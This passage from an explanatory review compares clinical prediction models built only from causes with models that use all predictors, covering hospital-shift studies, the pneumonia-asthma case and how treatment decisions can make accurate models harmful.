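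Short-term predictions for hospital patients lie somewhere in between. Although the task is called prognosis, a patient's laboratory results may already show early effects of an illness that doctors will recognise a day later.

### Causal predictors in hospital records

*REACT-LLM* used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to test causal predictors of seven outcomes, including death in hospital, sepsis, acute kidney injury and readmission within 30 days. The records contained 266 variables, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, many of them from the first 24 hours of intensive care.

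One of the seven outcomes was whether the patient had entered intensive care within 12 hours of arriving at the hospital. That had already been settled when staff took the measurements, so this was not a prediction about the future.

Three causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer a causal graph from data, produced lists of direct and indirect causes for each outcome. Six large language models then estimated each patient's risk using only the variables on a list. Accuracy was often lower than with all the variables, and it fell most with the lists from one algorithm, DirectLiNGAM. The lists from another, GES, consistently improved accuracy for three of the six language models.

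The researchers also let the language models edit the algorithms' lists or write their own. On the older of the two datasets, Gemini-2-Pro had an average AUC of 0.657 with all the variables, 0.640 with its edited version of the GES list and 0.656 with its own list. The AUC of a smaller model, Qwen3-8b, rose from 0.637 with all the variables to 0.645 with its edited list and 0.652 with its own. But its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.521 to 0.473 and 0.470, respectively.

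These results are weak evidence of how much accuracy an ordinary clinical model would lose. The language models had not learned from the hospital's records, and a shorter list may have helped Qwen3-8b simply by making the prompt easier to process. The researchers tested the traditional machine learning models only with all the variables, not with the causal lists. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.80 on the same dataset, far above either language model. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

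*Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct comparison from a 2023 study by Rashid, Chowdhury and Terejanu. In that study, a model using only the causes selected by the algorithm DirectLiNGAM classified disease less accurately than a model using all the variables. Hou and colleagues point out that the algorithm's assumption of linear relationships may have contributed to the loss. If an algorithm selects the wrong variables, the model may be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the causes-only rule.

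### Can algorithms supply the list of causes?

Causal discovery is difficult because different graphs can fit the same data. With only two variables, the data can't distinguish X → Y from Y → X without further assumptions. Some algorithms look for patterns of independence among many variables, which can settle the direction of some arrows but often not all. Others assume a particular kind of relationship. DirectLiNGAM, for example, assumes linear effects, random variation that isn't normally distributed, and no unmeasured confounders.

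Hou and colleagues applied two algorithms to 33 variables from 7,333 male patients, 4,799 of whom had heart failure. NOTEARS-MLP, which allows non-linear relationships, listed 12 causes of heart failure and ranked age first. DirectLiNGAM classified at least seven of those 12, including age, as effects of heart failure. At least the classification of age must be wrong, because heart failure can't change a person's age.

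The variables the algorithms agreed on are not necessarily causes either. Hou and colleagues made the yes-or-no diagnosis continuous by replacing it with a neural network's estimate of each patient's risk, and they removed the patients the network had misclassified. The algorithms therefore analysed a score that the network had calculated from the same 33 variables, and that score might not have the same causes as heart failure.

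A more cautious method is invariant causal prediction, which Kook and colleagues extended to outcomes such as survival times. It needs data from groups of patients that differ in some respect. The method fits a model to every subset of the predictors and tests whether the model's errors are related to the groups. It keeps only the predictors that appear in every subset for which the test finds no such relation. If the method's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that every predictor it returns is a cause, but it may miss many other causes.

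Kook and colleagues applied a method for identifying causes to survival data from 9,062 critically ill patients, grouped by their number of other illnesses. In an ordinary model with all eight candidate predictors, every predictor except race had a statistically significant association with survival. The causal method returned only age and cancer. A model limited to these two would leave out the patient's coma score, even though the method had not ruled it out as a cause. On roughly ten other real datasets, the method often returned no causes.

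Finding the Markov blanket doesn't require separating causes from effects, but it is still hard with many variables. Wan and colleagues tested three algorithms on simulated datasets with 1,000 observations each. Within the study's computing limits, one of the algorithms, GES, finished only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 variables and none with 100. With 200 variables, another, HITON-MB, found less than half of the true blanket on average. Prediction models trained on the variables the algorithms selected rarely did better than models trained on all the variables, although models trained on the true blanket often did clearly better.

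Language models can draw on medical knowledge that discovery algorithms lack, but they also mistake signs of disease for causes. In an example from *REACT-LLM*, GPT-o3-mini added white blood cell count to a list of the causes of sepsis, though doctors usually treat a high count as a sign that the body is responding to an infection. *REACT-LLM* had no true causal graph to check such lists against, and notes that one is rarely available for clinical data.

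## Do models built from causes hold up better in new hospitals?

A model that uses only causes should stay well calibrated in a new hospital if the assumptions of the invariance argument hold. It can still be less accurate there than a model that uses every available predictor, because it was less accurate to begin with. In a comparison of 16 prediction tasks on real data, models that used every available predictor did at least as well in new groups of people as models limited to causes. In simulations, models limited to causes have a clearer advantage, mainly in calibration.

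### The smoking example with a worse test

Suppose that a second hospital serves the same mix of 10,000 people as in the smoking example, but uses a cheaper test. The test is still positive in 90% of people with the disease. Its false-positive rate, however, is 50% instead of 10%. The hospital adopts the full model, which uses smoking and the test, without changing it:

| Group | People | With the disease | Predicted risk | True risk |
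|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, positive test | 1,740 | 540 | 69% | 31% |
| Non-smokers, positive test | 3,640 | 315 | 32% | 9% |
| Smokers, negative test | 1,260 | 60 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Non-smokers, negative test | 3,360 | 35 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The full model now predicts an average risk of 24%, when only 9.5% of people have the disease. The causes-only model still correctly predicts a risk of 20% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers.

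The full model still ranks people better than the causes-only model, with an AUC that falls from 0.93 to 0.79 but stays above the causes-only model's 0.68. The four groups keep the same order of risk, so the ranking gets worse only because more healthy people now test positive. The false-positive rate would have to exceed about 80% before the full model ranked people worse than smoking alone does.

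The causes-only model does better on squared error, which depends on calibration as well as ranking. The full model's error rises from 0.047 to 0.121, while the smoking model's stays at 0.081. Even predicting the average risk for everyone would give a lower error (0.086) than the full model. If doctors used the full model and investigated everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they would investigate 5,380 people, more than half the population, to find 855 cases. With the smoking model, they would investigate 3,000 people to find 600 cases.

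The second hospital could repair the full model by recording outcomes for enough of its own patients and replacing the four predictions with the true risks. The squared error would then be 0.075, slightly lower than with smoking alone. Doctors using the 15% threshold would investigate only the 1,740 smokers with positive tests and find 540 cases.

### A comparison on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the theory on tables of real data about people, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some groups within each dataset, such as regions or schools, and tested them on another. To predict income in New England, for example, they trained on data from the rest of the United States.

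They sorted the predictors using published research, official guidance and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a predictor causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced it. A wider list of "arguably causal" predictors also included those whose influence on the outcome was plausible but uncertain, and those that might both influence the outcome and be influenced by it. They applied the same strict standard to anti-causal predictors, which are influenced by the outcome.

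In the diabetes task, four of the 25 predictors were causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The wider list had 17, including obesity, diet and exercise, which people may change after a diagnosis. Six predictors were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and high cholesterol, which diabetes makes more likely.

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 types of model on each list and on all the predictors. They tried 50 settings for each type, which came to 42,000 models. They chose the settings using only people from the original groups, so the new group did not influence training.

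In all 16 tasks, the models with all the predictors had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new groups, within statistical error. The models with the wider list also matched or beat those with the strict, causes-only list in every task. When moved to the new groups, the models with all the predictors lost significantly less accuracy than the causes-only models in seven tasks. The causes-only models lost less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, because the model gave the same answer for every patient.

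In seven of the 16 tasks, the causes-only models behaved this way, mostly predicting whichever outcome was more frequent. The smoking example shows how such a model can look stable. Accuracy here means the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, and a model normally predicts "yes" when the risk is above 50%. The smoking model never predicts a risk above 20%, so it predicts "no" for everyone, which misses every case but is correct for 90.5% of people in both hospitals. The full model is correct for 93.5% of people in the first hospital and 83.9% in the second.

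The example also shows that a bad enough test can make the causes-only model the more accurate one, but this did not happen in any of the 16 tasks. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion with balanced accuracy, which gives people with and without the outcome equal weight, so the result did not depend on rewarding models for always answering "no".

### Adding effects, and methods designed to find causes

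Five tasks had anti-causal predictors: income, unemployment, poverty, diabetes and hypertension. Used alone, these predictors did no better in the original groups than predicting the same outcome for everyone, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. Yet adding them to the causal predictors improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt found astounding.

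A threshold effect may explain part of it. In the first hospital of the smoking example, a positive test alone implies a risk of 49%, so a model that used only the test would predict "no" for everyone, as would a model that used only smoking. With both predictors, smokers with positive tests have a risk of 69%, and the model can identify them as probable cases.

Nastl and Hardt also tried five training methods designed to learn relationships that stay the same across groups. One of them, invariant risk minimization, looks for a way to combine the predictors so that the same final formula is optimal in every training group. Eight tasks had enough groups for these methods, and none of the methods did better on any of those tasks than ordinary models trained on the wider list.

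Causal discovery algorithms did not help either. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks the researchers tried it on, and the PC algorithm, which looks for patterns of independence, in four of 14. PC listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

The researchers expected that they had misclassified some predictors, so they trained another 460,000 models, most of them to check whether these errors mattered. They removed causal predictors one at a time, added single predictors to the wider list and tried 500 random selections per task. The only exceptions came from one task, about pupils using an online learning tool, where models predicted better in new schools without the variable for the skill being tested, even though that skill clearly affects whether a pupil answers correctly.

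### The health tasks

Eight of the 16 tasks concerned health or health care, and they followed the general pattern. The number of predictors on each list, however, limits what they can show:

| Task | All predictors | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
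| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 |
| Length of intensive care stay | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The strict list for predicting death in hospital kept five of 7,491 predictors: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. It contained no diagnosis, blood pressure or laboratory result. The invariance argument requires all the direct causes of the outcome, and how ill a patient is must be among the causes of death. A poor result with these five predictors is therefore weak evidence about how a model with all the causes would perform. It better reflects how few causes cautious researchers can confidently identify in a hospital record.

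The wider lists have the opposite problem. The one for sepsis had 39 of the 40 predictors, so a model using it was almost the same as the model it was meant to be compared with. The one for death in hospital included vital signs that doctors routinely check. These influence survival because doctors use them to choose treatments, but they also reflect how ill the patient already is.

Some of the new groups were also unlike new hospitals. In the diabetes task, the groups differed by race. In the hypertension task, the researchers tested the models on people who were overweight or obese, and in the task on hospital deaths, on patients insured by Medicare. These groups contain different kinds of patients, but a new hospital may also have different machines, prescribing habits and record-keeping. Supporters of causal models worry most about those changes.

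Nastl and Hardt do mention one such case, in which an earlier team trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply in 2008, when the clinical information system changed, but held up well if the team first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt suggest this might support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. But grouping two codes for the same measurement corrects a difference in record-keeping, and it would help a model just as much if the model used effects of the outcome instead of causes.

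### The reply from supporters of causal modelling

Machlanski and colleagues re-examined the three tasks in which the causes-only models were furthest behind: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had published plots of how much each predictor's relationship with the outcome changed between groups. These relationships changed the most for many of the predictors labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in the insurance task, and hardly changed for many of the non-causal ones. A model with all the predictors could therefore rely on stable associations that the causes-only model lacked.

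Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured confounders distorted the relationships. Nastl and Hardt raise another possibility, that the effects differ from place to place. They note that smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. Place of birth could likewise affect income differently in New England than elsewhere, because employers and industries differ. In medicine, the effect of a risk factor on survival can depend on the treatment available.

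Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when a causes-only model wins. They generated the outcome as

y = ax + s(b·r) + random noise

where x is a causal predictor, r is a set of predictors they call non-causal, and a and b are fixed weights. They set s to 1 in the training data. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all the predictors did better. When s was −1, so that the associations with r reversed, the model that used only x did better.

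The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Suppose that r is a single predictor unrelated to x, that r and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that b is 1. The model with all the predictors then has a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with only x has an error of 1 + s²:

| Value of s in the new data | All predictors | Only x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
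| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

A developer would do better to leave r out only if the association with r lost more than half its strength. This fits the claim by Machlanski and colleagues that causal modelling helps only when the shift is large. Nastl and Hardt found the same in their own simulations. But the equation calculates y from both x and r, so r acts as another cause whose influence changes. The simulation therefore shows that unstable predictors do harm, which neither side disputes, but not that non-causal predictors are the ones likely to be unstable.

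The reply reconciles the results with the theory, because a complete set of causes and a fixed mechanism would still give stable predictions, and these tasks probably had neither. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data.

The reply is a much weaker defence of the causes-only rule as advice to developers. Hospital records also leave out causes, and experts sorting thousands of clinical variables will also make mistakes. Machlanski and colleagues criticise the comparison for not checking whether each predictor was stable before including it. But a developer needs data from more than one place to check this, and could use that data to choose the stable predictors directly, whether or not they are causes.

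Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should now provide real datasets on which those methods succeed. They also suggest why using all available predictors might work so well. If two groups differ only in how many people have each combination of predictor values, and each combination carries the same risk in both groups, then the best possible model for one group is also the best for the other. With a moderate number of predictors and plenty of data, ordinary methods may come close to that model.

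### Calibration and ranking in a dementia simulation

Fehr and colleagues studied a case where the theory's assumptions hold by construction. They used data from the 1,737 people in their dementia study to estimate the strength of each arrow in their causal graph. They then used the resulting equations to generate artificial patients for training and testing models of cognitive impairment.

They then changed one thing at a time to create four new populations. They lowered the average age from about 73 to 65 in the first and to 35 in the second. In the third, they reduced the share of people carrying the APOE ε4 gene variant from 47% to 5%. In the fourth, they made age, high blood pressure and the gene variant raise tau protein more strongly. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

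The researchers compared models that used the eight direct causes of impairment, its five direct effects or all 16 predictors. The effects included brain volumes and the score on a short memory and thinking test. When the average age was 35, the typical calibration error of logistic regression rose by 0.9 percentage points for the model using causes, 3.1 points for the one using all the predictors and 30 points for the one using only effects. When tau changed, the error rose by 1.4 points for the model using all the predictors but did not rise for the one using causes. Changing the gene variant made little difference, with a gap of only 0.8 points between the models using causes and effects.

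The AUC of models that used only effects fell slightly when the average age was 35, but rose slightly when it was 65 or when tau changed. The AUC of models that used only causes, or all the predictors, hardly changed. In every population, models with all the predictors had a higher AUC than those with only the causes.

The 30-point error comes from a model that uses effects alone, which few developers would choose. They usually choose between a model that uses only causes and one that uses all the variables. In these simulations, the causes-only model was slightly better calibrated but worse at ranking patients. Fehr and colleagues suggest investigating whether recalibration could correct the full model without harming its ranking, as it does in the smoking example.

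The type of model also mattered. Random forests and boosted trees were poorly calibrated even in the original population, and giving them only causes did not keep their calibration steady in the new populations. After tuning, random forests that used effects may even have kept their calibration better than those that used causes when tau changed.

These populations were artificial, and one was implausible. Lowering the average age to 35 reduced the share of people with impairment only from 70% to 68%, because the equations were fitted to a study of people aged 55 to 90 and wrongly implied that ageing slightly protects against impairment. Fehr and colleagues had no data from a real external setting, and they acknowledge that real populations usually differ in several ways at once.

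### Penalising non-causal predictors

Adaptive-CaRe penalises reliance on non-causal predictors instead of banning them, so it might seem to offer the advantages of both approaches. Bhasker and colleagues tested it on simulated patient data containing two causes of a disease, a symptom, a pure noise variable and a misleading variable. The misleading variable tracked the disease closely in the training data but was random in the test data, as might happen with an artefact of one hospital's procedures.

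An ordinary neural network had an F1 score of 0.99 on the training data and 0.81 on the test data. Adding the penalty narrowed this gap by lowering the training score to 0.89, but the test score stayed at 0.81. Two common ways of preventing overfitting gave lower test scores, 0.76 and 0.78. A logistic regression limited to the predictors on the algorithm's list scored 0.75.

None of these scores is impressive, because the symptom alone predicts the disease well. In the simulation, its values centred on 2 in people with the disease and −2 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1, in both the training and the test data. A rule that diagnosed anyone with a value above zero would be right for about 98% of the test patients. The penalty discouraged the network from using both the symptom and the misleading variable. The best model would have kept the symptom and dropped the misleading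 variable, but whether a predictor is a cause does not distinguish the two here.

In the simulated test on high blood pressure, the network scored 0.56 with a strong penalty, 0.67 with a weak one and 0.70 with ordinary methods of preventing overfitting. Bhasker and colleagues also predicted deaths in hospital among 500 real patients and report that the penalised network was competitive. They tested it by repeatedly holding back a fifth of those patients, so the result does not show how the method would perform in another hospital.

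### Choosing predictors by what is likely to change

Butler and colleagues propose that developers ask what will differ between hospitals before they decide which predictors to keep. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a new hospital because the monitors there give different readings from the original hospital's for the same patient. The staff notice that the patients' data look different, so they reweight the training records to resemble the new hospital's patients, but the predictions hardly improve. The remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

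The framework has four stages. Developers first define the outcome, the available predictors and the places where doctors will use the model. Next, they draw a causal graph and add a node for each thing that may differ between those places, with arrows to the variables it affects. They then check whether enough stable predictors remain and whether the hospitals have the resources to update the model. Finally, they choose a strategy, such as dropping a predictor, correcting it or retraining the model.

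For example, weight loss helps doctors diagnose lung cancer. If a country extends screening to more people, doctors will find some cancers before patients have lost much weight. In the graph, an arrow runs from the screening policy to weight loss, so developers can see that this symptom may no longer predict cancer as it did.

The same reasoning can justify keeping an effect of the disease. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it, and a model may learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Because marking habits differ between clinics, Butler and colleagues would remove the marks from the training images or train the model to ignore them. They would still let the model use the mole's appearance, even though it is an effect of the cancer.

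This approach depends on someone foreseeing the relevant change. Butler and colleagues accept that it may be unclear how to detect or even imagine some shifts, and that changes in a hospital's workflow or professional habits may be hard to put in a graph. They offer the framework as a way to compare possible solutions and describe no universal method.

A hospital that doesn't know whether a symptom is stable may be able to find out from a few of its own patients. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give an example about skin cancer in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Two populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one symptom looks. A second symptom may or may not differ. Developers can use plentiful records from the first population to train one model on the causes and another on the causes plus the second symptom. They can then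 choose between the models using a small number of patients from the second population whose outcomes are known.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved roughly how many of these patients the developers need. The number is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two models' squared errors in the new population, so halving Δ doubles the number. With fewer patients, no method can reliably identify the better model, though choosing the wrong one then adds little error. Large shifts tend to produce large differences in error, which is why causal knowledge helps most when hospitals are very different. They also note that ordinary models often beat causal ones on realistic benchmarks, because researchers usually can't identify the stable predictors from the data and because those predictors may be weak.

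### Evidence from real health records

Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, searched for methods of building clinical models that keep working in new populations. They included 18 articles: 13 of the 1,761 found in database searches that ended in August 2023, four found by following citations, and one they already knew of. The methods that used causal knowledge all assumed that researchers already knew which predictors were stable. One of these methods, the graph surgery estimator, uses a causal graph to remove the influence of unstable variables, but its developers tested it on simulated data and bicycle hire records rather than patient data.

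Some studies in the review did use several sources of real health data, but did not limit their models to causes. In one, researchers trained models on four of five American health databases, combined the models and tested the combination on the fifth, leaving out each database in turn. The combined models ranked patients better in the database left out, but were still poorly calibrated. In another, researchers gave more weight to the training patients who most resembled those in the new population. This consistently improved the AUC of models for detecting sepsis, but did not consistently improve the squared error of their predicted risks.

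Ploddi and colleagues think selecting causes as predictors is suitable for prognosis but not useful for diagnosis, where the predictors are symptoms. They call for researchers to compare the competing methods on simulated and real datasets. A fair test of the causes-only rule would need a reasonably complete list of causes, hospitals that differ in equipment and practice as well as in patients, and results for AUC and calibration. It should also report how the full model performs after recalibration, since a hospital with some outcome data of its own could use that version.

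## When does a treatment decision need a causal model?

A model can mislead doctors who use its predictions to change treatment, even in the hospital that supplied its training data. Its predictions describe what happened to similar patients under the treatment they received. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen to a patient under each option, which is a causal question. Mesinovic and colleagues cite pneumonia models that rated people with asthma as low-risk, which shows how much this difference can matter.

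### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, an American research project wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals, and about 11% of these patients died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

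The models seemed accurate enough to be useful. Of the roughly 30% of test patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

However, the records covered only people in hospital. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, acknowledged the same assumption. One of their rule sets classed 1,521 test patients as low-risk, of whom 15 died. That rate met the project doctors' target of about 1%, but these patients had all received hospital care.

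Asthma was one of the 46 predictors, but Cooper and colleagues did not report how the models used it. Rich Caruana, a member of the team, described the problem 18 years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The rule-learning program had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Logistic regression found the same pattern, and the team assumed that the neural network had too.

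Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. The models had found a real pattern in the records, but using it to decide who could stay at home would have been dangerous.

The team could correct the logistic regression by changing the weight on asthma. They also knew ways to repair the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected it because it might contain similar errors that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low-risk. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and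 a history of chest pain as protective, which the original team had not noticed.

The explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues did not test it against records of who received intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana attributes it to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably what had happened. He adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

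The lack of patients treated at home may also have contributed to the higher survival rate among people with asthma. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, those patients would have survived more often whatever treatment they received. The explanation matters because a patient with mild pneumonia might do well at home, while one who survived because of intensive care might not.

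### How a correct prediction can be dangerous

Suppose, with invented numbers, that intensive care explains the whole pattern. Untreated pneumonia kills 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of patients without it. Every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, which cuts their risk to 5%. The others go to an ordinary ward, which, to keep the example simple, has no effect on their risk:

| Patients | Risk at home | Treatment they received | Risk in the records |
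|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 15% | Intensive care | 5% |
| Without asthma | 10% | Ordinary ward | 10% |

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others, and a test on held-back patients from the same hospitals would confirm this. But if doctors then sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, they would send home all the patients with asthma and nobody else, and deaths among them would rise from 50 to 150 per 1,000.

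The causes-only rule would not prevent this, because asthma affects survival and is therefore a causal variable. Removing asthma from the model would not solve the problem either. If one patient in ten has asthma, the model would predict the average risk of 9.5% for everyone, which is still too low for an asthma patient who stays at home. In a model of the real records, other predictors, such as wheezing, might also have partly indicated who had asthma.

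Caruana recommends keeping such variables in a model that people can read and edit. This helps them notice a suspicious pattern, but they still have to decide what to replace it with. Setting the weight on asthma to zero would give these patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma, even though their risk at home is higher. The correct weight depends on what happens to patients with asthma at home, which the hospital records don't show.

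For some purposes, 5% is the right prediction. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to know how much money to set aside for the care of patients who survive. As long as doctors keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care, the company should expect 95% of them to live.

### Risk under usual care and under a chosen treatment

The insurer and the doctor need different probabilities:

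P(Y | X)

P(Y | do(T = t), X)

Y is the outcome, X is the set of predictors and T is the treatment. The first expression is the risk for patients with characteristics X under the care they usually receive. The second is the risk if doctors gave treatment t to all patients with those characteristics. "Do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing it. In the invented example, P(death | asthma) is 5%, but P(death | do(home), asthma) is 15%.

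Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the first quantity the risk "under current care" and the second a "potential risk". Ideally, a patient deciding whether to take a drug would know the potential risks with and without it. The difference between them is the drug's effect in patients with the same characteristics. One potential risk is sometimes enough. For example, if the risk without treatment is very low, a doctor may advise against the drug without knowing exactly how well it works.

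A model that includes the treatment as a predictor estimates P(Y | T = t, X), the risk among patients with characteristics X who received treatment t. These patients may differ from the others in ways that X does not record, so switching the treatment from "yes" to "no" in the model may not give both potential risks.

Van Geloven and colleagues use PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, to illustrate the problem. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, it predicts a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. This is no reason for her to stop the medication, because people who take it are more likely to have a past diagnosis of hypertension, which raises their risk and is not among the model's predictors.

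Another invented example shows how researchers can correct for a confounder of this kind. Imagine 1,000 people with the same values of X, 400 of whom have had hypertension. A drug reduces the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 15% in people with past hypertension, and from 8% to 6% in the others. Doctors prescribe it mostly to the first group:

| | Taking the drug | Heart attacks | Not taking it | Heart attacks |
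|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past hypertension | 300 | 45 | 100 | 20 |
| No past hypertension | 50 | 3 | 550 | 44 |
| Everyone | 350 | 48 (13.7%) | 650 | 64 (9.8%) |

Overall, the drug appears to raise the risk, even though it lowers it in both groups. To estimate the potential risks, researchers can calculate the risk separately in each group, then average the results according to the size of the group in the whole population:

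P(Y | do(T = t), X) = Σ P(Y | T = t, C = c, X) × P(C = c | X)

Here C is the confounder, past hypertension, and the sum is over its values c. The risk with the drug is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 6% = 9.6%. Without the drug, the risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 8% = 12.8%.

This calculation is valid only if researchers have measured all the confounders. They cannot confirm this from the data alone, so they must state and defend the assumption. Each group must also include people who received each treatment. In the invented pneumonia example, no patient with asthma stayed at home, so no analysis of those records could reveal the 15% risk.

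A randomised trial avoids confounding because it assigns treatment at random. Researchers can then use ordinary prediction methods to estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option in the trial. However, van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. If participants stop taking their treatment, researchers may again need causal methods to estimate the effect of taking it long term.

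Some trials would also be unethical. Cooper and colleagues rejected randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital, because some severely ill people would probably have to stay at home. They suggested randomly giving some doctors access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also planned to build models from the records of patients treated at home or in hospital.

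### Causal blind spots

Van Geloven and colleagues call the errors people make when they interpret ordinary predictions as potential risks "causal blind spots". These errors can arise whether developers include the treatment as a predictor, use data only from patients who did or did not receive it, or ignore it.

When developers include the treatment in a model, both confounding and the way they selected patients can mislead them. Several models built from patients with heart conditions predict a lower risk of death for those who are obese. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who developed heart disease without being obese were more likely to have other causes, such as harmful genes. If those causes are more dangerous, obesity will look protective in these data, but gaining weight would not remove a patient's other risks.

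Including a treatment's consequences in a model can also hide part of the treatment's effect, as with smoking and blood pressure in Carriero and colleagues' simulation. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, a model showed a lower risk of covid-19 death among smokers than among non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. Although the researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

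Building the model only from people who did not take blood pressure medication would not have corrected the PREDICT result. It would still predict about 11% for the 75-year-old woman, because those people tend to be healthier than she is. Models built only from treated patients have a similar problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that used only patients who had received ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Eleven of the studies stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

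If developers ignore treatment, their model predicts the risk under current care, as the pneumonia models did. Van Geloven and colleagues raise the same concern about QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins to prevent cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored that some people began taking statins during the study. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar people later took the drug that the doctor is now considering.

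Data collected before the treatment existed are an exception. Nobody in those data received it, so an ordinary model estimates the risk without treatment, although that risk may have changed since.

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which treatment decision a model should inform and what treatment its predictions assume. They suggest adding these items to reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI. Their 2024 preprint also mentions the alternative of using ordinary prediction models only for purposes other than treatment decisions, such as planning care or offering patients psychological support.

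### Accurate models that harm patients

When doctors act on a prediction, they may change the outcome it predicted. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients this way while its AUC stays the same or improves.

They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit.

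Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the second, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model correctly predicts 60% and 40%, and its AUC is 0.60. After the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the second group, 200 more patients die within six months. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

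A model that helps patients can appear to get worse. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have heart attack risks of 20% and 5%, and nobody takes a statin. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a statin that halves their risk. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' risks are now closer, at 10% and 5%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes get worse. They derived conditions for both in a simple setting with one yes-or-no predictor and one treatment. Before using the model, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so they treat one of the two groups defined by the predictor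 and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same.

In this setting, a model is self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, and it is not self-fulfilling if the treatment lowers that probability in both. Using the model harms a group if its patients lose a treatment that helped them or start one that makes their outcomes worse. These results don't depend on the model's AUC in the original data.

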